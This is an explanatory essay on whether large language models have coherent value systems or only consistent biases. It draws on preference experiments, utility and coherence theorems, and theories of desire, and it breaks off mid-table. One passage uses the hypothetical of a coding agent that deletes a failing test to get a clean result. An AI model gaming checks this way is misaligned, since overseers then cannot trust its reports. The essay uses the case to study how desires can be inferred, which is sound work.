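# Do Large Language Models Have Coherent Values, or Only Consistent Biases?

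## The two claims and how they differ

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Researchers can ask such a model which of two outcomes it prefers, then repeat the question with hundreds of other outcomes. The answers often form a pattern. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models merely parrot opinions or have coherent values that shape their decisions. They concluded from experiments on 23 models that value systems had already emerged.

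The weaker claim is that a model's outputs are biased in consistent ways, either because its training text was biased or because the form of the question influences the answer. The stronger claim is that the model has a *value system*, meaning a set of evaluations that fit together, extend to new cases and help determine what the model does. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #48* presented the 2025 findings as a challenge to the view that AI outputs are "merely reflections of training data biases".

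That contrast confuses where a model's evaluations come from with how they are structured. Everything a model does comes from its training, and Mazeika and colleagues themselves suspect that shared training text explains why larger models' rankings resemble one another, but human values have sources too. A value system differs from a set of biases in how its evaluations fit together and what function they serve, regardless of their origin.

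### Pretraining, post-training and the default persona

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers build an AI assistant in two stages. In *pretraining*, they train a network to continue documents such as books, news articles, computer code and forum threads. Continuing a story about two rival colleagues requires some model of what each wants and believes, so the network learns to produce the words of many characters. In *post-training*, developers give the network dialogues between a user and a character named the Assistant, and adjust the network so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what the developers want. A *persona* is the character a model is presenting, and the Assistant is the default persona.

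A model can drift from its default persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found that post-training tied three open-weight models only loosely to that persona, the Assistant. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own workings, often moved the model toward other characters. Users can also change the persona deliberately with a prompt. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians, the preferences it gave as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those it gave as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. One network can therefore produce several preference rankings, so "the model prefers X" is shorthand for "the model, presenting its default persona, picks X more often than the alternative".

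### Preference, consistency and coherence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a *preference* as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to an agent, compares one thing with another, and concerns value rather than fact. Experimenters cannot observe an evaluation, so they count choices. Most use a *forced choice*, a question the model must answer by picking one of two options. Whether a program can have evaluations at all depends on what values are, which philosophers dispute.

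A model is *consistent* if it gives the same answer when someone repeats, rewords or translates the question, or reorders the options. A *bias* is a systematic lean in outputs, either toward some content (a nationality, a party) or toward a feature of the question (the option listed first). A biased model can easily be consistent, since a strong lean toward some content makes it repeat the same answers.

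*Coherence* concerns how answers to different questions fit together. Preferences are *transitive* if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They are *complete* if, for any two options, one is preferred or both are valued equally. When both conditions hold, a single ranking of outcomes could explain all the answers. A *utility function* represents that ranking by giving preferred outcomes higher numbers. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 5, −2 describe the same ranking of three outcomes.

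Apparent completeness is somewhat suspect when choices are forced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids of Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. A forced choice would still make her pick one, and the data would then contain a preference she does not have. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of research on language models, arguing that two-option questions mix real preferences with artifacts of the format.

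### Three people choosing drinks

Suppose an experimenter repeatedly asks three people to choose between two drinks, listing each drink first in half of the trials. The *position picker* always takes the drink listed first. The *circular chooser* takes tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, every time. The *noisy ranker* usually takes tea over coffee and coffee over juice.

| Responder | Tea over coffee | Coffee over juice | Tea over juice | Ranking behind the answers |
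|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position picker | 50% | 50% | 50% | None |
| Circular chooser | 100% | 100% | 0% | None possible |
| Noisy ranker | 80% | 80% | 94% | Tea, coffee, juice |

The position picker's behavior is perfectly regular, but it doesn't rank the drinks. Anyone who knows the order of the list can predict every answer without knowing what the drinks are. Language models also show this habit. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no clear favorite in a pair, it tended to answer "A" whichever option was listed there, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They interpreted the habit as a learned way of expressing indifference, because their utility models fit much better when they averaged over both orders and so counted such pairs as 50–50. The better fit shows that 50–50 describes those pairs well, but not that the model is expressing anything, since a mere habit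 of choosing by position when nothing else settles the answer would produce the same numbers.

The circular chooser is consistent and incoherent. She never contradicts herself on any single pair, but no utility function can represent her preferences, because it would have to give tea a higher number than coffee, coffee a higher number than juice, and juice a higher number than tea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such preferences cannot guide a choice from all three options, since whichever she takes, she prefers another. It also describes the "money pump" argument, in which a stamp collector with circular preferences pays ten cents for each of three swaps and ends up with her original stamp, thirty cents poorer. That argument rests on disputed assumptions about how preferences for stamps and for money combine. Even a careful chooser can have circular preferences if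 a different feature of the options decides each pair.

A single scale accounts for all the noisy ranker's choices, even though she looks the least reliable of the three. When asked twice to choose between tea and coffee, she gives the same answer only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Her choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, which *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) applies to contests between algorithms. The model gives each option a score, and the chance of picking an option is its score divided by the sum of the two scores in the pair. If tea scores 16, coffee 4 and juice 1, she picks tea over coffee with probability 16/20, or 80%, coffee over juice with probability 4/5, also 80%, and tea over juice with probability 16/17, about 94%.

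On this scale, the two 80% rates determine that the third must be 94%. If she had chosen tea over juice only 60% of the time, the ranking would have stayed the same, but these scores would have overstated how strongly she prefers tea to juice. Bradley–Terry is one of the *random utility models*, statistical models in which each choice compares two underlying scores plus random noise. Mazeika and colleagues use a related model with bell-shaped noise, the Thurstonian model, which would predict about 95% here if the noise were equal for every drink.

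Noise also produces cycles. If the noisy ranker answers each of the three questions once, her answers form a cycle about 7.5% of the time, compared with 25% for someone flipping a coin. A single cycle in a model's answers therefore proves little, and we need to compare the rate of cycles with the rate that noise alone would produce. Some people do choose like the noisy ranker. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports an experiment in which people with damage to part of the frontal lobe made each of ten pairwise choices fifteen times, for art, for brands and for gambles. Their answers varied from trial to trial, but all of them fitted a probabilistic model of transitivity.

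### Four claims of increasing strength

Several steps separate the claim that a model's outputs are regular from the claim that the model has a value system, and evidence for one step does not count as evidence for the next.

1. *The answers repeat.* For a given pair, in either order, the model picks the same option at about the same rate each time an experimenter runs the test. The claim has to be about rates, or the noisy ranker would fail it while passing the harder test that follows. Picks that track the position or label of an option count against it, and so do rates that drift from one run to the next.

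2. *The answers fit one ranking.* More cycles than noise would produce count against this claim, as does a fitted utility function that fails on pairs left out of the fitting. Success is weaker evidence than it may seem. Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, cite a common view among philosophers that such representations "come cheap", and hold that the true test is whether the preferences generalize to new cases.

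3. *The ranking holds in new wordings, contexts and cases.* A paraphrase that reverses a preference counts against it. So does an improvement that makes an option lose: if a model takes A over B, it should also take a better version of A over B. Slides for the same work, MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, show the model GLM-4.5 Hybrid choosing between ten minutes of human happiness and saving one alligator from death. As the happiness on offer grew more intense over seven levels, the model became less likely to choose it at two of the steps. A change of task can also do the damage. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found choices that varied little under paraphrase but shifted when the same question came up inside a job such as writing a news article or a Reddit post.

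4. *The ranking guides action.* What counts against this is a model whose conduct does not change when outcomes it ranks highly are at stake. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes such a test. The experimenters first found coherent preferences with paired choices, then tested whether the preferred outcomes worked as incentives on writing tasks such as persuasive essays and grant abstracts. In a reply under *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, they report that the high-utility incentive did not raise performance above a baseline that prompts demanding effort or assigning a role easily beat. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies (2025)* likewise reports only a weak correlation between the values that researchers' probing methods detect and the actions models prefer.

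A bias can also drive behavior. A shopping agent that favors the first item on any list will buy the first product on the page. The fourth claim is that the ranking measured in the experiment affects the model's behavior, which is narrower than the claim that something in the model does.

A model can also fail by degrees, especially at the third step. Ajavi and colleagues distinguish a directional signal from a full ranking. A model may generally choose an option more often as it improves, consistently enough for a statistical fit to predict many choices it wasn't fitted to, yet still rank neighboring levels in the wrong order. Unlike a model that picks by position, such a model responds to the quality of the options, but it lacks the single ordering that coherence requires. Someone who holds that models have only consistent biases can accept the first claim in full and much of the second,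 whereas someone who attributes a value system to them needs all four.

### Predicting untested choices

Nobody can test a model on every case it will meet. Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes, which make 124,750 pairs. An experimenter who queries the model on only some of those pairs has to infer its choices on the rest.

The drinks example shows when such an inference is possible. Suppose we add water to the menu and the noisy ranker takes it over coffee half of the time. Water then gets coffee's score of 4, which yields predictions about two pairs she has never faced: she should take tea over water 80% of the time and water over juice 80% of the time. If the same scores hold for larger menus, she should pick tea from the original three about 76% of the time. For the circular chooser, the result for water and coffee doesn't help predict her choice between water and tea, and her pairwise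 answers don't help predict what she would take from a menu of three. The position picker is the easiest to predict, provided one knows the order of the list. A bias toward a feature such as list position can generalize well to new choices that involve that feature, but it doesn't help predict which outcomes a model would bring about unless those outcomes happen to correlate with the feature.

Ajavi and colleagues connect coherence to trust. If an agent's choice in one situation doesn't help predict its choice in a related one, people cannot rely on it outside the conditions of its training, even if every choice they have checked was acceptable. Ajavi and colleagues also ask that the agent's values fall within a range that a pluralistic society can accept. Coherence would make an agent with terrible values predictable, but also more dangerous.

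The two claims also call for different responses. An experimenter can cancel a bias toward the first option by presenting the options in both orders. But if a model ranked some people's lives below others' and acted on that ranking, the model itself would need to be changed, because the ranking could affect decisions that no one thought to test.

A ranking that passes every laboratory check may still hold only in the laboratory. Trhlik and colleagues had five models compare countries on subjective traits such as "better vibes". Relative to its average across contexts, every model leaned further toward the wealthy countries of the Global North when asked a bare question, and further toward the Global South when writing a video script. Researchers usually measure preferences with bare questions, and using those answers to predict the scripts would have overestimated every model's lean toward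 the Global North.

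## What a fitted utility function proves

A *representation theorem* gives the conditions under which a utility function can fit a set of choices. Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality* that such theorems run in both directions. Anyone who pursues a well-defined objective will obey certain rules of choice, and if someone obeys those rules, some objective fits all their choices. The second direction lets researchers fit a utility function to a model's answers, but it doesn't establish what produced those answers.

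### Turning a ranking into numbers

The simplest representation theorem covers a finite list of outcomes and assumes only that preferences are complete and transitive. Transitivity must cover ties here, so if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. If someone likes tea best, coffee and water equally, and juice least, we can give each drink a number by counting the drinks it is at least as good as, including itself. Tea gets 4, coffee and water get 3 each, and juice gets 1.

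Comparing two options' counts always recovers her preference between them. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is also at least as good as everything B is at least as good as, so A's count cannot be lower than B's. If she strictly prefers A to B, A's count is higher, because it includes A itself and B's does not. Completeness ensures that every pair is either a tie or a strict preference, so this covers every case.

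The utility numbers add nothing to the ranking, so the substantive finding is that a ranking exists. How much that proves depends on the number of outcomes. With three outcomes compared in pairs and no ties, there are eight possible patterns of answers. Six of them are rankings, so someone flipping a coin would produce a ranking 75% of the time. With ten outcomes, there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns, of which only 3.6 million are rankings, so a coin flipper would produce one about once in 9.7 million attempts.

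A perfect ranking of ten outcomes therefore rules out random answers, but the answers could still follow a rule that has nothing to do with the outcomes' merits. Someone who always picks the drink whose name comes first alphabetically will rank coffee above juice, juice above tea and tea above water. Her answers are complete and transitive, so the counting method will produce a utility function from them.

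### What gambles add

A ranking cannot settle whether coffee for certain is better than a coin flip between tea and juice. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a representation theorem for such gambles, which they called lotteries. It has four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, which now have to hold for gambles as well as single outcomes. The other two are new:

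- *Independence*: if X is better than Y, then a chance p of X is better than the same chance p of Y, provided that the rest of the gamble is the same in both cases.
- *Continuity*: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if some utility function u exists such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher *expected utility*. This is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

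U(gamble) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

To find the numbers, we can set tea at 1 and juice at 0, then find the gamble between tea and juice that she likes exactly as much as coffee for certain. If that gamble gives a 70% chance of tea, coffee gets 0.7. We can then predict her other choices. She should keep coffee rather than trade it for a coin flip between tea and juice, which is worth only 0.5. She should also prefer a 40% chance of tea (and otherwise juice), worth 0.4, to a coin flip between coffee and juice, worth 0.35.

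The spacing of the numbers now matters. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for tea, coffee and juice give the same ranking as 100, 5 and −2, but different predictions about gambles. A coin flip between tea and juice is worth 2 on the first scale, the same as coffee, and 49 on the second, almost ten times as much as coffee. Only changes of unit and zero point, like those between Celsius and Fahrenheit, leave every prediction about gambles the same.

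Random utility models also produce spacing, but from how often a chooser's answers vary. The noisy ranker chose tea over coffee 80% of the time and coffee over juice 80% of the time, so a random utility model places coffee's utility exactly halfway between the other two. Her choices between gambles might still put coffee 0.7 of the way from juice to tea. No theorem guarantees that the two measurements agree, so an experimenter who finds that they do has learned something new about the chooser.

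### Testing a finite set of choices

The classical axioms cover every comparison an agent could face, but an experimenter observes only finitely many. Andrews points out that the continuity axiom rules nothing out when the set of options is finite. He therefore recommends results from the economics of *revealed preference*, which give exact conditions for finite data.

One of these is Afriat's theorem, about shoppers with a budget. Suppose someone spends $10 on drinks each week. In the first week tea costs $1 and coffee $2, and she buys two teas and four coffees. In the second week the prices swap, and she buys four teas and two coffees. In each week the other week's basket would have cost only $8, so she could have bought it and had $2 left for more drinks. Her choices therefore imply that she prefers each basket to the other, and no utility function on which more is better can fit both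 choices.

By Afriat's theorem, a utility function fits the data exactly when no such contradiction occurs, whether between two choices or along a longer chain. Economists measure how badly a shopper fails by how far they must shrink her budgets before the contradictions disappear. Here they must shrink them to 80%, because with $8 she would have had nothing left after buying the other basket.

If a system passes such a test, no further test of the same data could show that it is irrational by that standard, as Andrews notes. New data still could, and many different utility functions usually fit the same finite set of choices.

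### The money-pump argument

Some writers on AI safety have argued that we can expect utility functions in advanced AI without measuring anything. Their argument begins with money pumps like the one that cost the stamp collector thirty cents. The same trick works on the circular chooser. She starts with a cup of juice and three cents, and pays a cent each time to swap juice for coffee, coffee for tea, and tea for juice. She ends up with juice and no money, though she could have kept the juice and all three cents by refusing every trade.

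Her strategy is *dominated*, meaning that another available strategy does better in some respect she cares about and worse in none. The general argument has two premises: that any agent whose choices do not maximize expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies, and that sufficiently advanced agents will not do so. If both are true, such agents behave as if they maximize expected utility.

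In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) rejects the first premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes the four axioms and does not mention dominated strategies. Another often-cited theorem, the complete class theorem, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. To show that agents who violate an axiom lose money, one needs a money-pump argument with its own assumptions, and Thornley thinks this argument fails for the completeness axiom.

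His case depends on the difference between indifference and a *preferential gap*, an attitude that completeness rules out. If someone is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either pot will make her prefer it. But if she cannot rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album, she may still be unable to rank them after we add a dollar to the egg.

Such a person can lose money. Suppose she holds the egg and a dollar. She does not prefer the pair to the album, so she may trade both for the album. She does not prefer the album to the egg alone either, so she may then trade the album for the egg and end up a dollar poorer.

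However, her preferences permitted these trades without requiring them. Thornley proposes a rule that protects her, which is never to take anything strictly worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, she declines the egg alone and keeps the album, which she does not consider worse. He proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can reason backward from later choices to earlier ones. Such an agent avoids every dominated strategy without having a utility function. This also weakens the case for the other axioms, since the money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity in Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book on the subject all assume completeness.

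### Replies to Thornley

Some critics objected to Thornley's title because theorems relevant to coherence obviously exist. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted the logical point but thought it was harmless that writers had left out the condition "if an agent has complete and transitive preferences". A year later, Thornley replied that completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish. He also conceded that AI systems trained in standard ways might maximize expected utility for other reasons.

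A more substantial reply came from Charlie Steiner, who suggested in a comment on the post that after enough decisions, an agent following Thornley's rule would look from the outside like one with complete preferences. Such an agent has to remember what it has turned down, and each refusal restricts its later choices. Thornley accepted that the agent could come to look this way, but only after a wide enough variety of decisions, which might take a very long time or never happen.

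John Wentworth once argued that an agent could have incomplete preferences without following a dominated strategy. *Why Not Subagents?* retracts that view, because such an agent can commit itself to more complete preferences that serve its original ones strictly better. Suppose an agent wants both tea and coffee, has no exchange rate between them, and refuses any trade that loses it some of either. It will soon face one of two equally likely offers: ten coffees for one tea, or ten teas for one coffee. It would normally refuse both, but if it commits in advance to accept whichever offer comes, it gains an average of 4.5 teas and 4.5 coffees. This gives the agent a reason to adopt a rough exchange rate, under which it accepts ten for one but can remain undecided about eleven for ten.

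Thornley's assumption that the agent knows which trades are coming may be the weakest part of his case. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C. If it picks C, it will then pay a cent to move up to B and another to move up to A, which it could have had for nothing. An agent that foresaw the trades would have picked A. In the discussion under his post, Thornley said he had become less convinced that foresight was a reasonable assumption when predicting advanced AI, so there might be reason to expect transitive preferences.

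Neither side's argument shows that any particular language model has a utility function, but the egg and the album suggest a test. When a model's picks depended on the position of the options, Mazeika and colleagues treated the pair as a 50–50 tie. Such a tie could reflect indifference or a gap in the model's preferences, and to distinguish them with forced choices, the experimenter has to improve one of the options. Suppose a model picks A and B equally often but picks an improved version, A+, over A 90% of the time. On a Bradley–Terry scale, A and B then have equal scores and A+ scores nine times as much, so the model should also pick A+ over B 90% of the time. If it picks A+ over B only 50% of the time, no set of scores can fit all three results, even if a fitted function predicts the model's other choices well.

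### Any behavior maximizes something

Whether an agent has been money-pumped depends on what its preferences are about. Thornley imagines an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. It is wasting money if it cares about flavors, but it may be getting exactly what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades. Similarly, someone who pays to travel to Paris and back ends up where she started with less money, but we don't usually think she has been cheated, because she wanted the trip.

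Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, uses this freedom to construct a utility function that fits any behavior. Let h be everything that has happened to a system so far, and let a be an action. Define U(h, a) as 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and as 0 otherwise. The system gets 1 at every step, and any other way of behaving would get less, so the system maximizes this function whatever it does.

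The position picker, who always takes the drink listed first, shows how little a fitted utility function proves. If the outcomes are tea, coffee and juice, the only utility function that fits her choices gives all three the same number. But if we count "tea, listed first" and "tea, listed second" as different outcomes, a function that gives 1 to anything listed first and 0 to anything listed second explains all her choices, and she appears to have a strong and perfectly coherent preference.

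The same method makes the circular chooser's answers consistent. If we treat "tea when the alternative is coffee" and "tea when the alternative is juice" as two different outcomes, and do the same for the other drinks, there are six outcomes. Each appears in only one question, so no two of her answers can conflict.

*A simple toy coherence theorem* replies that coherence concerns utility over things specified beforehand, not whether some utility function can be found that fits. Its example is a system that moves through a series of states and assigns value only to the last one. If the system sometimes picks A over B and sometimes B over A when it could reach either, any values it is maximizing must rate A and B equally. For some patterns of behavior, these equalities link all the final states, so the only values that fit rate every final state the same. This is true of the position picker,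 since she takes tea over coffee in one order and coffee over tea in the other, and her choices involving juice also change with the order. If the system may also assign value to the steps along the way, every pattern of behavior is again optimal for some set of values.

This reply succeeds, but experimenters still have to test whether a system is coherent. Fixing the outcomes makes that test possible but gives no reason to expect the system to pass. Training may provide a reason, because grading a system only on final results tends to weed out strategies that lead back to where they started, though grading each step separately won't necessarily do so.

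Another answer to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts his argument as technically sound but considers when a utility function helps predict behavior. A utility function for a robot that only twitches takes longer to write down than "it will twitch again" and predicts no better. But assuming that a chess program is trying to win helps an observer predict moves that would otherwise be hard to foresee.

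### When a fit is informative

Shah's function is useless for prediction because writing it down requires already knowing what the system will do. A fitted utility function avoids this problem when it has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are choices to explain. For 500 outcomes, a random utility model of the Bradley–Terry kind needs 499 numbers, since only differences in utility matter. In principle, 499 well-chosen pairs are enough to set them, and the model's predictions can then be tested against the other 124,251. If the experimenter lets an outcome's utility depend on its position or on the alternative it is paired with, the adjustable numbers can multiply until there is nothing left to predict.

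So experimenters have to fix the outcomes before they look at the answers, and they should judge the utility function on choices not used to fit it. Even then, high accuracy can come from very coarse preferences. Suppose a model can only sort 500 outcomes into two equal groups, good and bad, and picks at random within each group. About half of all pairs contain one outcome from each group, so a function that captures only this split will predict about 75% of unseen choices correctly. With five equal groups, from very good to very bad, the figure rises to about 90%. A function can therefore reach 90% accuracy even if the model has no preferences between outcomes in the same fifth of the scale. To find out whether the model has these finer preferences, an experimenter has to report accuracy separately for pairs of outcomes with similar fitted utilities.

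Predicting choices between unseen pairs of familiar outcomes is also easier than predicting choices that involve new outcomes. A list of 500 scores has no score for a 501st outcome, so predicting one requires an assumption about what the scores depend on. If saving ten people scores 2 and saving a thousand scores 6, for example, then saving a hundred should score between 2 and 6. If a model's choices put it below 2, a set of scores can still describe those choices, but the model lacks the consistent preference for saving more lives that the first two scores suggested.

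The alphabetical chooser passes all of these tests so far. Her choices are easy to predict, both on unseen pairs and for new drinks. She will take cocoa over coffee, for example. But a change of language exposes her. In French the drinks are *café*, *eau*, *jus* and *thé*, and water moves from last place to second. This counts against her only if the experimenter decided beforehand that water and *eau* are the same outcome. Andrews treats redescribed outcomes as the same when testing language models. He recommends describing each choice problem in several ways and counting any contradiction between the model's choices across descriptions as a violation. He also suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, because it is not clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

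Andrews wants developers to penalize violations of the axioms in training as well as measure them, which is possible because nobody has to supply correct answers. He says coherence is not enough for good behavior. A system that satisfies every axiom has beliefs and a utility function, but "both could be terrible". The penalty is zero for any coherent ranking, so it can't help a developer choose between a ranking that treats all patients' lives as equally important and one that favors patients whose surnames begin with A.

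## What it would take for a model to have values

The alphabetical chooser has a utility function, but few people would say that she values drinks whose names start with C. A system with no desires could hardly have values, though wanting something is not enough to value it. Philosophers of mind disagree about what wanting is, and so about whether the chooser wants what she picks. Some think it depends on what a system would do, some on how well desires explain its behavior, and some on what goes on inside it.

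### Desires as dispositions to act

According to *dispositionalism*, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who put it this way, defined belief alongside desire because we can infer the two from behavior only in combination. Someone who walks to the kitchen may want tea and believe the kettle is there, or she may want to avoid a guest who never goes in there. If we tell her the kettle is now in the living room, she will turn around only if she wanted tea.

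The same ambiguity arises with a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs. Suppose it deletes a test that its program keeps failing. It may be disposed to get a clean result by any means, or to do what the user wants, having wrongly concluded that the test is obsolete. An experimenter can tell the agent that the user relies on the test. If the agent then repairs the program instead, that supports the second explanation. On this account, the best evidence that an agent has a desire is that it pursues the same end by different means as its information changes.

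Answers to hypothetical questions are much weaker evidence. A model that picks "a thousand lives saved" over "a free bicycle" is disposed to give that answer, but this doesn't show that it would act to save lives. The answer would be stronger evidence if the model had reason to think its choice would direct a real donation. Experiments that test whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly therefore bear on this account more directly than questionnaires do.

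*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that some AI systems already have desires. Its main example is the *language agent*, a program that surrounds a language model with written records of memories, goals and plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, each agent had a backstory and a growing list of observations, which GPT-3.5 used to write the agent's plan for the day. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan. The paper concludes that the agent wanted the party to succeed, since that goal unifies many otherwise unrelated conversations.

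The argument is convincing if dispositionalism is true, but it doesn't show that the language model wanted anything. Someone could replace one sentence in the agent's description, and the same model would plan a funeral just as diligently. The problem is that the disposition lasts only as long as that sentence stays in the description. It doesn't matter that the goal came from outside, because people also get desires from parents and advertisements. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves doubt that a language model outside such a program has stable enough desires to count as an agent.

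Some dispositionalists think desire also requires dispositions to feel. On the hedonic theory, wanting something to be true means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true, so no behavioral test could settle whether a model has desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that people can act from duty without feeling pleasure. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) also allows that language models may have beliefs and desires in an undemanding sense, but urges more caution about consciousness.

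### Desires as the best explanation of behavior

*Interpretationism*, associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system has the desires that best explain and predict its behavior. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, say that a good explanation of this kind must, roughly, be simple enough and accurate enough across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never occur. Gravity predicts an apple's behavior better than a desire to reach the ground does. Cell biology might in principle predict that someone will buy coffee, but it is far easier to predict this from her desire for coffee.

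We should therefore attribute desires to a system only if they explain its behavior better than rival explanations do. Shah's all-purpose utility function fails this test because it is as long as the behavior it describes, and the rule "take whatever is listed first" explains the position picker's choices better than any desire would. For a language model, the rivals include "it follows the prompt" and "it repeats what is common in its training text". On this account, we could conclude that a model has desires if a short list of evaluations predicted its refusals, plans and choices in new situations where the rivals failed to. A close fit to old answers would not be enough, nor would a successful prediction that a rival also makes.

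Lederman and Mahowald apply the account to a puzzle about names. They begin with the view that language models are cultural technologies that, like libraries or printing presses, pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, a model's words get their meaning from the human text it was trained on. Lederman and Mahowald then asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although probably nobody had used it for him before.

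Lederman and Mahowald think the name would have referred to Robespierre even if a random text generator had produced the same prompt by chance, so its meaning need not come from the person who wrote the prompt. They also consider whether the meaning comes from the intentions of the model's trainers, creators or readers. A simpler explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. They conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

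Many philosophers will object to this starting point. In a passage quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers grants that language models seem interpretable as having desires, but adds that most philosophers do not think being interpretable as having a belief is enough for having one. He prefers the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Even if we accept interpretationism, the example tells us little about values. The model needed an intention about one name. A user's request prompted that intention, and it had no role after the conversation ended.

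### Desires as internal states

According to *representationalism*, a desire is an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in causing behavior. Jerry Fodor required that such states have content and causal powers, and that common-sense generalizations about belief and desire be largely true of them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that the Smallville agents meet these conditions easily, because their desires are English sentences in a file that shapes what they do.

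An ordinary language model has no such file, so researchers look for desires in its *activations*, the temporary numerical states it passes through while processing text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two conditions for an activation pattern to represent something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, and the model must use the information.

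Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, shows why both conditions matter. Researchers trained a probe, a simple program that reads the model's activations, to classify each square as black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. But Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a powerful probe might have computed the state of the board from traces of the moves, rather than reading it from the model. To rule this out, researchers altered the activations for particular squares. The model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, which showed that the model was using the information.

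To count as a model's own desire, an internal state must also drive the model's own conduct, including in tasks where nobody has asked about preferences. A model continuing a story about an ambitious executive may represent his wish for promotion and use it to write his next line, but that doesn't mean the model wants a promotion. Similarly, a state that encodes "A is better than B" might describe the preferences of a character, the user or a typical writer. Probe and steering experiments on preferences therefore have to show that the state they study meets this condition.

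Probes can also detect the wrong feature. Millière and Buckner describe tests in which probes meant to detect which statements a model treats as true did worse than chance on the negations of statements they had learned to classify. A preference probe could likewise detect pleasant wording instead of preference. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that such methods are too fragile unless they are grounded in behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein are more hopeful because researchers can inspect everything inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. That access helps researchers find out what causes an answer, but they still need behavior to decide whether the cause counts as a desire.

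### The problem of instability

In the 2026 version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, but leave open whether they have the stable dispositions that beliefs and desires require. Coding agents provide some evidence that they do, since these agents break a goal into parts, test their work and change course when a plan fails. But users set the agents' goals, many sessions start without memory of earlier ones, and alignment training may produce only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt.

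They consider instability potentially the most serious threat, since a slight change in a question can produce very different behavior. One reply they suggest is that each conversation creates a separate agent. An agent playing chess in one conversation would want to win, and would have no interest in a poem that another agent wrote in an earlier one. These agents could have desires, but the desires would last only as long as the conversation. An experimenter who fits a utility function to thousands of separate conversations would then be combining data from thousands of agents, so any stable ranking must come from what those agents share.

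A single hidden goal, such as pleasing the user, might also explain all the varied behavior. But that goal could explain almost anything unless we specify what pleasing the user involves, which would make the hypothesis testable. A model with this goal should change its answers when the user hints at the opposite view. If its ranking stayed the same despite such hints, that would count against the hypothesis.

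### The network or the persona

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, offer a different explanation of the instability, which is that a language model plays characters and has no single character of its own. They compare this to a game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and keeps it throughout the game, but a chatbot may not have chosen one and simply gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits those earlier answers. Similarly, a conversation narrows the range of characters the model could be playing without selecting just one.

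On this view, the characters can appear to have preferences, but the underlying system has none. Coaxing threats out of a chatbot shows that it can play a threatening character but doesn't reveal its true self, because it is "role-play all the way down". *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) similarly holds that a model starts with no particular set of beliefs, and that the text so far narrows down the beliefs and desires of a hypothetical author.

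Pooling the answers of several characters can be misleading. Suppose a model plays three characters equally often, each with a coherent ranking of drinks.

| Character | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tea | Coffee | Juice |
| B | Coffee | Juice | Tea |
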